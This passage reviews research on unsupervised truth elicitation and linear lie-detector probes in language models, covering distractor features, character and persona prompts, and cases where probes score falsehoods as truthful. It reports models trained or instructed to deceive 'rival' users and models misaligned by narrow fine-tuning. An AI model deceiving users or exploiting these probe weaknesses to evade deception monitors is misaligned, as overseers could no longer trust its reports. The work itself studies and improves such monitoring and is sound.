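If consistency cannot distinguish between the surviving features, the most salient one is selected, and this is sometimes not truth, even when nobody has planted a distractor. COPA is a dataset of questions about everyday cause and effect, such as whether guests whose host served them dinner were more likely to be gracious or to go hungry. At the answer token, the top direction in Schouten and Bloem's analysis was only 53% accurate. They examined the items with the most extreme scores and found that it separated unpleasant outcomes from pleasant ones. The second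 direction identified the more plausible outcome with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs.

Before any labels were examined, the COPA results suggested that the pairs differed in more than one respect. Two directions stood out as consistent, whereas for Amazon reviews one direction was far more consistent than the rest. CCS was also less reliable on the datasets where no single direction stood out. Checking whether one direction stands out is useful for a researcher without labels, but it would not detect a dataset in which truth is weak and one other feature is strong.

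The same distractor can be dominant in one dataset and secondary in another. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" and "Shed" to texts from DBpedia, a topic-classification dataset, the first principal component corresponded to the correct choice and the second to the added word, so PCA still classified topics well.

### Adding features of different strength

Canavan and colleagues compared features of different kinds in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model a maths problem from GSM8K with two solutions, one correct and one incorrect, followed by the claim that the first was more correct than the second. The halves of each contrast pair labelled this claim true or false. In separate experiments they added three features, each unrelated to which solution was correct:

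- A professor's opinion: a line before the solutions stated that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two.
- Punctuation: one solution contained extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- Tense: one solution was in the past or future tense instead of the present.

They tested CCS, PCA and several other methods. One was zero-shot prompting, where the researcher compares the model's scores for the two answers. Another was bootstrapped prompting, where the model labels some examples, sees them with its own labels as worked examples, and labels again. A third was easy-to-hard generalisation, where the researcher trains a probe with labels on an easy task (here, statements that one number is larger than another) and applies it to the hard one.

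The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the altered punctuation and within 2 points with the altered tense. Each feature, like "Banana" and "Shed", was the same in both halves of a pair, so it could influence PCA only through its interaction with the answer token.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion does more damage because it is more salient to the model. That is plausible, but they infer salience from the damage instead of measuring it separately. They could test this idea by calculating how much of the variance in the difference vectors each feature explains, which only requires knowing where they added it.

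Unlike punctuation and tense, the professor's opinion can serve as evidence about which solution is correct. It gives some reason to favor an answer when the model cannot solve the problem without writing out the steps, and the prompt does not reveal that the researchers chose that answer at random. Part of the drop may therefore reflect a change in the model's estimate of which solution is correct, not only distraction.

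### When two features compete

In two further experiments, Canavan and colleagues used unedited datasets in which two features compete. One of them, LIAR, contains statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political stance. When the researchers asked in the prompt whether a statement was left-wing, the predictions of all methods agreed more with the stance labels, as intended. When they asked whether it was factually correct, the predictions still agreed more with stance for all methods except probes built by combining many principal components.

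Civil Comments contains news site comments labeled for toxicity, sexual explicitness and similar properties. When the prompt was about sexual explicitness, the predictions of every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the explicitness labels.

The Civil Comments result is clearer evidence for salience than the LIAR result. Llama 3.1 8B may lack the information to tell whether many of the claims in LIAR are correct, in which case no method could extract the answer, and a method would pick up whatever other pattern remained in the activations. The model can distinguish toxicity from explicitness using only the comment itself, yet the prompt was usually too weak to determine which one a method followed.

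Simpler features can also dominate. In the test on computer commands, unsupervised methods did poorly even with balanced data, which Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues attribute partly to salient features such as the length of the answer. In another test, using the larger Llama 3.1 70B, they mixed maths solutions with political value statements that have no correct answer. A good method would have scored the political statements in the middle of the range, but CCS separated the maths from the politics.

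### Ensembles and easy labels

Even if the most salient feature is not truth, one of the next few might be. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions or the leading principal components. They tried two ways of weighting the probes.

Consensus weighting uses no labels. It adds the probes one at a time, each with a weight of +1 if it agrees with the current total on more than half of the training examples and −1 otherwise. This may do little to pick out truth, because a random direction usually has some component along each salient feature, and reversing the probes that disagree makes these components add up. The sum then tends towards the feature with the highest variance, much as PCA does.

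The other scheme weights each probe by its AUROC on the easy task about numbers. The weight rises steeply with AUROC, so a probe at 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one at chance. Canavan and colleagues also trained a single probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss for the hard questions and a supervised loss for the easy ones.

These methods sometimes beat the existing ones, but none did so reliably. Only the combinations of principal components avoided political stance on LIAR, but they did not avoid the competing feature on Civil Comments. On the maths problems with a professor's opinion, the researchers also rescaled the probes so that those with high variance would not dominate the total. This made performance worse. Variance is a poor guide to truth, but ignoring it gives equal weight to many directions that contain little more than noise.

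Training on easy labels can't remove a probe's dependence on a distractor that is missing from the easy data. Nobody mentions a professor in the statements about numbers, so a probe's weight on the professor's opinion has no effect on its accuracy there. Training on those statements removes features that give wrong answers about numbers but leaves this weight unchanged. Once the opinion varies in the hard data, even a small weight can affect the probe's answers if the model represents the feature strongly. This may also be why probes trained only on easy labels followed political stance on LIAR. An easy dataset would be more useful if it contained the hard dataset's distractors, but the researcher has to know what they are.

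### Whether truth-like features are few enough to check

A defender of unsupervised methods can accept all this and reply that only a few features in a model behave like truth. A researcher could then find them all, for instance by repeatedly searching for a direction uncorrelated with those already found, and identify the one that represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this reply to Burns.

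The last step, choosing among the remaining candidates, may need few labels. Labeling a question that splits the candidates evenly rules out half of them, so seven well-chosen labels would be enough to pick one out of 128. A researcher might manage without labels by looking at questions that no person can answer. A feature for what people believe should be near the middle of its range on these questions, while a feature for what the model knows might not be.

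Farquhar and colleagues expect many candidates. They argue that a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures, superstitious people and celebrities believe, and that each of these could be a truth-like feature. They do not count such features in any model. A defender could answer that the model doesn't need to compute a celebrity's view of a maths problem unless the prompt brings it up. The number of candidates that vary in a given dataset has to be measured. The COPA analysis found two prominent directions, which supports the defender, but for some other datasets Schouten and Bloem found no clear point at which to stop counting.

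Choosing among the candidates may be harder than counting them, because it requires labels for questions on which the candidates differ. Those are mostly difficult or disputed questions, for which trustworthy labels are scarce. On easy questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, nearly everyone agrees. The search may also return directions that mix features. If two features are equally strong, PCA can return any two perpendicular mixtures of them, and if truth correlates with political stance in the data, a search for uncorrelated directions cannot return both unmixed.

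Stricter consistency conditions would rule out more non-target features. Theorem 1 relies on CCS checking a statement only against its negation. A rule that links several statements, such as that "A and B" is true only if both A and B are, would exclude most arbitrary properties. For example, naming an animal breaks this rule, because "Cats are mammals and Paris is in France" names an animal but "Paris is in France" does not.

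*Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of this more demanding kind. It searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The method was competitive with training on human labels on common misconceptions, maths problems and ratings of helpfulness.

Farquhar and colleagues agree that additional conditions could remove the most trivial distractors, but they doubt that any set of conditions would isolate a model's own knowledge, because a coherent person's beliefs satisfy the same logical rules as the truth. Bootstrapped prompting gives an example of a coherent alternative to the truth. Canavan and colleagues describe it as about as accurate as Wen's method while needing much less compute, but when they applied it to the political value statements, it ended up classifying all the liberal ones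 as correct.

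## Described characters and adopted personas

Consistency checks cannot rule out a direction that tracks someone's beliefs. A prompt can introduce those beliefs by stating a character's opinion about the item, by describing the character's habits and leaving the model to infer the opinion, or by telling the model to speak as the character, so that the model itself writes the false answers. Stated opinions affect unsupervised methods most clearly, while inferred opinions affect them much less reliably. Researchers have mostly tested adopted personas on probes trained with labels, and some of those probes rank true statements below false ones once the model is in character.

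Models represent what characters believe. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that linear probes on single attention heads could read the belief of a story's protagonist, and also the belief that follows from the full information in the text. Some heads contained enough information for both. An extraction method can therefore pick up a character's belief instead of the truth wherever the two differ in the data.

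### Opinions stated in the prompt

After "Banana" and "Shed", Farquhar and colleagues tried a more realistic distractor. The prompt described a character, Alice, as an expert on the sentiment of film reviews whom everyone agrees with and copies. The review was followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. Then came the question "What do you think?" and an answer, which was "I think it is positive" in one half of the pair and "I think it is negative" in the other. Alice's opinion is the same in both halves, so it can affect the difference between them only by interacting with the answer word.

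On Chinchilla, CCS, the top principal component and k-means all predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the sentiment of the review. CCS runs agreed with one another, unlike in the "Banana" experiment. In a plot of the top three components, the pairs separated mainly by Alice's opinion and then by sentiment within each group. Farquhar's group found the same result at every layer they tested.

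T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model, also needed only one statement of the opinion. In T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of the same model with extra training on following instructions, the effect of one statement was too weak to see. The researchers therefore had the prompt repeat the opinion in further sentences, for example that Alice says "it's clearly positive". With five statements the methods mostly followed Alice's opinion, although CCS runs disagreed again. The researchers suspect that instruction training made the model more robust. The two models are the same size, which supports this, but they are only one pair.

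Farquhar and colleagues also offer a rival explanation of their own result. The probe may not follow Alice's opinion at all. It may only detect whether the two sentiment words, hers and the final one, are the same. In this dataset the two explanations predict the same thing every time:

| Alice's word | Final word | Alice would agree | Words match |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | yes | yes |
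| positive | negative | no | no |
| negative | positive | no | no |
| negative | negative | yes | yes |

The repetition experiment can't distinguish a probe for Alice's opinion from a probe for matching words, because each extra statement of the opinion also repeats the word. A researcher could separate them by wording the opinion differently. If the researcher writes that Alice hated the film, a probe for her opinion should still work, but a probe for matching words has nothing to match. If the researcher writes that Alice is certain the review is not positive, the two probes should give opposite answers.

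The wording of the prompt allows another explanation. In the prompt, everybody copies Alice, and the last word is somebody's answer. A model that uses this information should predict that the last word will match Alice's opinion, and the probe may detect only whether it does. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* gives some evidence from smaller models by comparing their answers with and without Alice's opinion in the prompt. A model that copied her random opinions would be right about half of the time. Phi-3 was right 92% of the time with her opinion and 93% without it, so it hardly copied her. Mistral-7B fell from 68% to 59% when her opinion was included, which could reflect some copying. The other models are harder to interpret because most were not much better than chance even without her opinion, and nobody published the same figures for Chinchilla.

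The Mistral-7B probes in the same paper were less affected than Chinchilla's. With Alice in the prompt, the top component of Mistral-7B's activations was 68% accurate on sentiment and CCS averaged 56%, compared with 85% for logistic regression with labels. Most CCS runs were near chance on sentiment, but only a few predicted Alice's opinion instead. A probe that predicted neither may have learned how the truth of the text combines with the distractor, as with "Banana" and "Shed". Its predictions would then depend on whether Alice is right about the review.

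### Opinions that the model has to infer

Farquhar and colleagues then removed the stated opinion. They used DBpedia, where the task is to choose which of two topics a text is about, and put three worked examples before each question. In these, Alice correctly labels a text about an album, then mislabels two texts about companies. The prompt explains that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "Company" and will avoid it again in the next example.

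Every item begins with the same examples, so no word in them reveals Alice's next answer. To predict it, the model has to work out whether the new text is about a company and, if so, reverse the correct choice. Half of the texts were about companies and the rest covered thirteen other topics. The researchers set the sign of each probe using only the other topics. A probe that matched Alice's answers would then be right about the other topics but have an accuracy far below 50% on companies.

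On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes did this. The others classified companies correctly, although all the probes were trained on the same data and differed only in their random initialization. The top principal component and k-means were mostly unaffected by Alice and stayed accurate on companies. But a plot of the top three components showed four clear clusters, one for each combination of the correct choice and company or non-company, so these methods came close to finding a direction that followed Alice.

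A little algebra explains why the CCS probes split so sharply. Let *a* be +1 if choice 1 is correct and −1 if choice 2 is, and let *c* be −1 for companies and +1 for other topics. Alice's choice is then *a* × *c*. If a probe gives a weight of *u* to the correct choice and *w* to Alice's, its scores are

other topics: (*u* + *w*) × *a*

companies: (*u* − *w*) × *a*

If both weights are positive, the probe classifies statements on the other topics correctly. It also classifies every statement about companies correctly if *u* is larger, but gets them all wrong if *w* is larger. A small difference in the final weights can therefore move the accuracy on companies from nearly 100% to nearly zero. Negated statements have the same structure, with "not" in place of companies.

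It is somewhat unclear which answer is correct here, because each half of a pair ends in "Alice says" followed by one of the choices. Read literally, this is a claim about what Alice says, and she gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, so the half with the wrong topic is true. A probe that tracks her answers may therefore be classifying the claims correctly. The experiment with film reviews is less ambiguous because its last sentence gives the speaker's own view.

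The effect has also been hard to find in other models. T5-11B's probes mostly learned to tell companies from other topics and did poorly on the rest of the task. T5-FLAN-XXL's probes were accurate on both kinds of text. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* repeated the experiment on three models and could not reproduce the result on any. On Mistral-7B, a few CCS probes were at chance on companies, but none came close to zero accuracy, and the top component was 100% accurate.

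The paper suggests that these models are too small, since Mistral-7B has a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters. But the models' own answers show that they had understood Alice's habit well enough to imitate it:

| Model | Companies, honest Alice | Companies, anti-capitalist Alice | Other topics, honest Alice | Other topics, anti-capitalist Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 39% | 98% | 62% |
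| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 17% | 98% | 53% |
| Phi-2 | 98% | 39% | 94% | 90% |

Model size may still affect how much of the variance Alice's choice accounts for, and the paper favours this version of the explanation. The choice of layer may also matter, since Farquhar and colleagues read Chinchilla's activations less than halfway through the model, while the Mistral-7B activations came from three quarters of the way through.

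A defender of unsupervised methods would count Mistral-7B as a success, because its output was right about 39% of the companies while a direction extracted without labels was right about all of them. Burns and colleagues hoped for this kind of result when they looked for truth in the activations. The evidence against the methods here comes from about half of the runs of one extraction method on one model.

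### Answers attributed to Professor Smith

A prompt can also attribute the answers to a speaker without giving any opinion. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their default prompt contained a question, an answer and a request to judge the answer true or false. A "professor" version first described a Professor Smith, who had been instructed to read each question literally, research each answer carefully and avoid common myths, and then presented the answers as his. A "literal" version kept the instructions but left out the professor.

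Both longer prompts gave better accuracy than the default on Chinchilla, especially for the top component and k-means. Since the literal version helped too, the gain cannot depend on a professor in the prompt. The differences were less systematic on the other models, and T5-11B was mostly at chance whatever the prompt.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method which detected knowledge should not care whether the prompt asks for a literal reading. This is less convincing for TruthfulQA than it would be for most datasets, because a literal reading can change which answer is correct. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* found many ambiguous questions in TruthfulQA and got results there that varied too much to interpret. It therefore used CommonClaim, a set of statements that also includes common misconceptions. The accuracies for Mistral-7B were:

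| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Top principal component | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| The model's own answers | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The top row suggests a simpler reading than the paper's conclusion that the prompt changes the knowledge feature itself. A probe trained with labels did equally well under all three prompts, so the information was already present in the default condition, and the longer prompts probably raised its share of the variance. In the bottom row, the model's own answers got worse under the professor prompt, which counts against the idea that the prompt made the model more knowledgeable. These results fit the general dependence on salience better than they fit a direction that follows a professor's beliefs.

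### Personas that the model adopts

The model doesn't have to take the side of either Alice. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues studied models that answer in character. They wrote system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation, for 15 personas whose beliefs contradict established facts. Five exist in the real world (such as a flat-earther and an astrologer), five come from fiction (including a wizard from Harry Potter and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*), and five are historical (such as a medieval physician and an astronomer who places the Earth at the centre of the universe). Most of the prompts are a single short sentence, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther."

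Each persona received about 100 questions on which its beliefs conflict with the facts. The researchers put every question to Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, and each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once in character. When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set, the assistant said the landing was real and the conspiracy theorist said the government faked it. A language model filtered the answers, and one of the researchers checked the rest by hand. They kept 1,486 questions, which gave 8,916 responses across the three models at two answers each.

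They define a lie as a statement that contradicts the default assistant's belief, even if it agrees with the persona. They measured that belief by sampling the assistant's answer five times, and discarded questions on which the assistant was factually wrong. The definition reflects a concern for safety, since a false answer misinforms the user whatever led the model to give it.

They then tested eight earlier linear probes for truth, lying or deception, plus a version of one of them adapted to conversations. The probes differ mainly in their training data:

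- One learned from true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, each following a request to state a fact. This is the adapted version of the probe used by Marks and Tegmark and by Bürger and colleagues.
- The probe from *Representation Engineering* comes from a principal component of differences. Its pairs contain the same true statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be untruthful.
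- Cooney and colleagues ask the model "Did you lie?" after each answer and read the activation at its reply.
- Cundy and Gleave's probe learned from truthful and dishonest responses to the same context.
- MacDiarmid and colleagues use a single contrast pair, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "yes" and "no", and subtract the "yes" activation from the "no" activation.

In this test, every true answer follows the assistant's prompt and every false answer follows a persona's, so a probe that detected only the words "You are a staunch flat-earther" would have an AUROC of 1. On Llama, nearly all the earlier probes trained on conversations scored well, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But several of the probes were trained on data with the same flaw, where the instruction to be honest or dishonest reveals the label.

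Von Klinski and colleagues removed the cue by placing both the true and the false answer after the persona's prompt, as if the flat-earther had given each of them, so the system prompt could no longer separate them. The AUROC of the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328, meaning it scored the persona's falsehood as more truthful than the truth about two times in three. The AUROC of Cundy and Gleave's probe barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901.

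The model never wrote the true answer in character, so unfamiliar text could have confused the probes. To check this, the researchers placed both answers after the assistant's prompt instead, which makes the false answer the unfamiliar one. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.991. Only the speaker had changed between the two tests, not the answers, which is strong evidence that the probe's direction depends on who is speaking. A model in character as a flat-earther may well treat a statement that the Earth is round as the lie.

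### Tests that set truth against other features

Several features change sides when both answers follow the persona's prompt. The false answer is the one that the persona believes, the one the model is more likely to produce, and the one that obeys the instruction to play the part. Von Klinski and colleagues built a separate test for each of these features, with truth on the opposite side:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a game in which false answers score points. After 16 rounds, mostly of rewarded falsehoods, it finds the false answer more likely than the true one in every example.
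- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the answer may agree or disagree with her view.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for a number in square brackets. The correct answer comes in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong one follows the instruction.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama. The last row is a probe that the researchers trained themselves.

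| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona's prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest responses | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
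| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Compliance impairs the probes most. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on it, and the exception, which uses the question "Are you being deceptive?", ranked answers in reverse on some of the other tests. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that many probes detect features that happened to accompany truth in their training data, and that these features help explain the failures with personas.

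The first half of that conclusion is well supported for probes trained on instructed lies. It is harder to apply to the original version of the truth probe, which was trained on plain statements with no instructions to comply with and still scored 0.070 on compliance. Perhaps the model represents a wrong format and a wrong fact in a similar way, as something wrong with the text, and a probe for false statements detects both.

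The second half needs more caution because the tests poorly predict how well a probe works with personas. Cundy and Gleave's probe had the lowest compliance score of any probe, yet it was the best of the earlier probes when both answers came after the persona's prompt. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests, but its AUROC was 0.171 when both answers came after the persona's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign that other confounding features have yet to be found. Obeying a rule about brackets may also have little in common with staying in character.

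The prompt states Nora's opinion outright, as it does Alice's in the film reviews, and most of the probes in the table did not respond to it. But the same probes could fail when the model spoke as a persona whose opinion the prompt never mentioned. Described and adopted beliefs are therefore different risks, and passing a test for described beliefs is little evidence that a probe can handle adopted ones.

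The likelihood test has a weakness that recalls the dispute over matching words. Before each answer, the prompt gives a one-word "factual assessment" of the question, which is the correct answer. A probe could score 1.000 just by detecting whether the model's answer repeats that word.

### A probe trained on instructions to answer wrongly

The new probe learned from simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, in three equally common formats. In the first two, an affirmative or negated statement follows a request to state a fact. In the third, the system prompt conflicts with the truth. For example, it tells the model to answer "No" to every question, and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both answers and labels "Yes" as honest, although it disobeys the instruction. The model assigns more than 99% of the probability to the obedient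 answer. The honest answer in these examples is therefore both disobedient and unlikely, so a probe that relies on compliance or likelihood gets them wrong.

Von Klinski and colleagues point out that perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, because they designed the training data around the same features. The persona result is more informative, since no persona appears in the training data. When both answers followed the persona's prompt, the new probe's AUROC was 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. Cundy and Gleave's probe scored above 0.900 on all three models and did slightly better than the new probe on Gemma 3, at 0.934. But its Gemma 3 score was 0.885 when each answer followed its own prompt, whereas the new probe never fell below 0.900 in either condition.

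On Llama, much of the gain came from changing which token the probe reads. The original truth probe reads the last token of a statement and scored 0.607 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. Reading the marker that ends the model's turn instead raised the score to 0.898. Adapting the training data to conversations then made little difference, and adding the wrong-answer instructions raised the score to 0.975. On compliance, the score was 0.164 after the change of token and reached 1.000 only when the instructions were added to the training data. On Gemma 4, the persona result also depended on the instructions, with an AUROC of 0.215 for the adapted truth probe and 0.988 for the new one.

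Fictional personas were the hardest for the new probe on all three models. When both answers followed the Harry Potter wizard's prompt, its AUROC was 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3. The researchers suggest this is because training texts describe fictional worlds so fully that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real world.

They acknowledge that they tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters, and only personas that a system prompt sets up in a single exchange, whereas models often drift into a persona over a long conversation. They expect that other confounding features exist and that their probe could fail where those features vary.

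### Whether role-playing changes the truth signal

If a probe fails on a persona, either the probe was tracking the wrong feature or the persona has changed how the model represents truth. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested for the second possibility in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They used ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five typical characters of past eras. For each, they collected 120 false statements that the person would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the person would have known to be false. Darwin, for example, would have believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. Both groups of statements are false today, so a probe that tracks only truth should score them alike whether or not the model is in character.

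They trained a truth probe on 1,600 plain statements and scaled its scores so that ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They then gave Llama 3.3 70B its personas by several methods. A system prompt made the model identify as the character in every test. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character had the same effect 98% of the time, but it raised the truth score of false beliefs from the character's era by only 0.05, to 0.43. Statements that were both true and accepted in that era scored 0.86.

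The model's behaviour also suggests that the beliefs were shallow. The researchers wrote one of the era's false beliefs as the model's own answer, then replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned model defended the claim 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims. It often withdrew the claim while staying in character. The model was more likely to defend claims with higher truth scores, which is some evidence that the probe measures something the model uses, although the correlation was weak (0.21).

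Personas did affect the probe's scores. Whichever method the researchers used to introduce a persona, scores held up better for false statements the character believed than for ones the character rejected. With a system prompt, this held for all 15 characters. However, the effect depends on how it is measured. For the fine-tuned models, the gap was clear with the original probe but disappeared when the researchers retrained the probe on each model and put the scores on the common scale. The effect may also come more from historical context than from any one character. When the researchers introduced a persona through 32 biographical facts, facts from the other characters' lives produced about three quarters of the effect on Llama, but none on the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

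Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate false statements that a person would have believed from those the person would have rejected. It was 95% accurate, and its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction. What a character would endorse and what is true can therefore lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so contrast pairs that vary only one of them could isolate it. But superseded theories and plain errors may also differ in other ways, such as how plausible they sound, and the probe may have used those differences.

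Some kinds of training had deeper effects. Open Character Training, which trains a model on a written account of a character's outlook and on its own self-descriptions in character, made Llama defend the era's false beliefs 62% of the time. It also raised the truth scores of those beliefs by 0.20 relative to statements the person would have rejected. The largest changes came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, here bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. Truth scores for false claims that deny atrocities or praise their perpetrators rose by 0.28, although none of the medical advice concerned history. That model also defended harmless false statements when challenged, so this behavior is not specific to harmful beliefs.

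This kind of training also rotated the truth direction. The direction from the misaligned Llama model had a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the original, compared with 0.97 after ordinary persona fine-tuning. A direction extracted before such training may no longer be the best one afterwards, and a researcher who reuses it can mistake a rotated direction for a changed belief. Sturgeon's group checked for this by scoring the misaligned models with the original probe, and the rise was even larger.

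The results of the two studies are compatible. According to Sturgeon and colleagues, a persona prompt leaves the distinction between true and false largely intact, and von Klinski's new probe could still detect it, scoring 0.976. The earlier probes therefore failed because of what they had learned, not because the information was gone. The comparison is weaker, though, because Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's turn, so the model read the false claims rather than making them, an objection von Klinski and colleagues raise. Scoring the statements in the model's own turn did not change the results much, but the model had still not generated them itself. Sturgeon's probe also resembles the plain-statement probe that did little better than chance on von Klinski's personas, although it was read much later in the model, where it separated ordinary true and false statements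 well in a conversation.

Longer role-play can have a much larger effect. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a scripted debate between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the model's representation of which answers are factual flipped back and forth with the side it was playing. The paper attributes this to role-play rather than a change in what the model knows. The topic may matter as much as the length, because whether a model is conscious has no settled answer for a persona to contradict. Each side also restates its position at every turn, whereas a prompt consisting only of "You are Charles Darwin" doesn't mention the aether.

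## Truth, belief and what the text implies

Other things besides a speaker's opinion can coincide with truth in a set of contrast pairs. Two invented prompts illustrate them.

The first prompt contains an encyclopedia entry that names Paris as the capital of France and an instruction to answer correctly as a helpful assistant. The answer is "The capital of France is Paris." The second contains a made-up news report that Australia has moved its capital to Sydney. The model plays Tom, a geography teacher who has not seen the report, in a game whose rules forbid him to name Canberra. Tom has obeyed the rules in every earlier round. This time the answer is "The capital of Australia is Canberra."

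A truth direction might track any of six candidates, which give these verdicts on the two answers:

| Candidate | Paris answer | Canberra answer |
|---|---|---|
| Truth in the world | yes | yes |
| The model's default belief (what it treats as true without a special prompt) | yes | yes |
| What the speaker holds | yes | yes |
| What the preceding text supports | yes | no |
| The likely continuation | yes | no |
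| The answer the task prescribes | yes | no |

Each of the six candidates gives only a yes or a no for a sentence, so a researcher needs at least three sentences to tell them all apart. Truth in the world and the model's default belief are especially hard to separate, because they differ only where the model is mistaken. Researchers who test truth probes acknowledge such ambiguities. Sturgeon and colleagues, for example, say that their probe for role-playing models may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

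### From held-out accuracy to truth

A probe's high accuracy on held-out data from the same dataset directly supports only the premise that the probe has learned something general. Researchers commonly conclude from this accuracy that the probe detects truth, but that conclusion also rests on other premises.

The conclusion also depends on truth being the only feature that fits the labels, but all six candidates fit them equally well on plain statements such as the one about Paris.

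Holding out a random fifth of the dataset usually won't expose a probe for the wrong feature, because the candidate features agree there as often as they do in the training data. If the prescribed answer differs from the truth in 30 of 1,000 held-out items, a perfect probe for the prescribed answer scores 97% against the truth while getting all 30 wrong. The researcher has to score those 30 items separately to see the difference.

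Finally, "reads truth" can suggest that the model relies on the feature. Accuracy cannot show this, because activations also contain information that doesn't affect the output. To test it, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

### Perfect aliasing

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (September 2026) examined what happens when truth and the prescribed answer agree on every training item, which the paper calls perfect aliasing. The experiment is a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. The prompt also assigns a letter to each value, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The letters change in every trial so that a probe cannot find the prescribed answer by looking for a particular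 letter.

The probes predict the secret bit from the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. On ally trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are the same number, so training a probe on either set of labels produces the same weights. Ally data alone therefore cannot show whether the probe detects the secret bit or the prescribed answer.

On rival trials the two labels are opposites. Take a random rival trial with a secret bit of 1 and another with a secret bit of 0. The probe's AUROC for truth is the chance that the "1" trial scores higher, with a tie counting as half. The prescribed answers are the other way round, so the AUROC for the prescribed answer is the chance that the "0" trial scores higher, again with a tie counting as half. These possibilities cover every outcome, so

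AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

If the prescribed answer is always the false one, a probe that scores 0.1 for truth scores 0.9 for the prescribed answer. The low truth score does not show that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for deceiving rivals until it did so in every test trial. Over three training runs, probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials at the final layer. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations. Other models gave similar results, with one informative exception:

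| Model | Rivals deceived | Fitted on ally trials | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, different training settings | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |

With the different training settings, Llama gave every rival the same answer, which was false about half the time. Its probe fitted on ally data mostly followed the secret bit. Perfect aliasing therefore leaves both interpretations of a probe possible.

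In four reward-trained models, the cosine at the final layer between the ally-fitted probe and the probe fitted on both kinds of trial (the mixed probe) was 0.53 to 0.59, so the mixed probe is not just the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed. If the mixed probe is a pure truth direction, and the rest of the ally-fitted probe is a prescribed-answer direction at right angles to it, then the ally-fitted probe gives the prescribed answer about 1.4 to 1.6 times as much weight as truth. As in the algebra for the anti-capitalist Alice, the larger contribution decides the ranking when the two conflict. The prescribed answer therefore reverses the ranking on rival trials if the two features are about equally strong.

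The mixed probes had about 700 training examples and the ally-fitted probes about 350, so some of the gain could come from the extra data. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. Mixed fitting also requires labelled examples of deception, which a researcher may not have for a model that nobody has caught deceiving.

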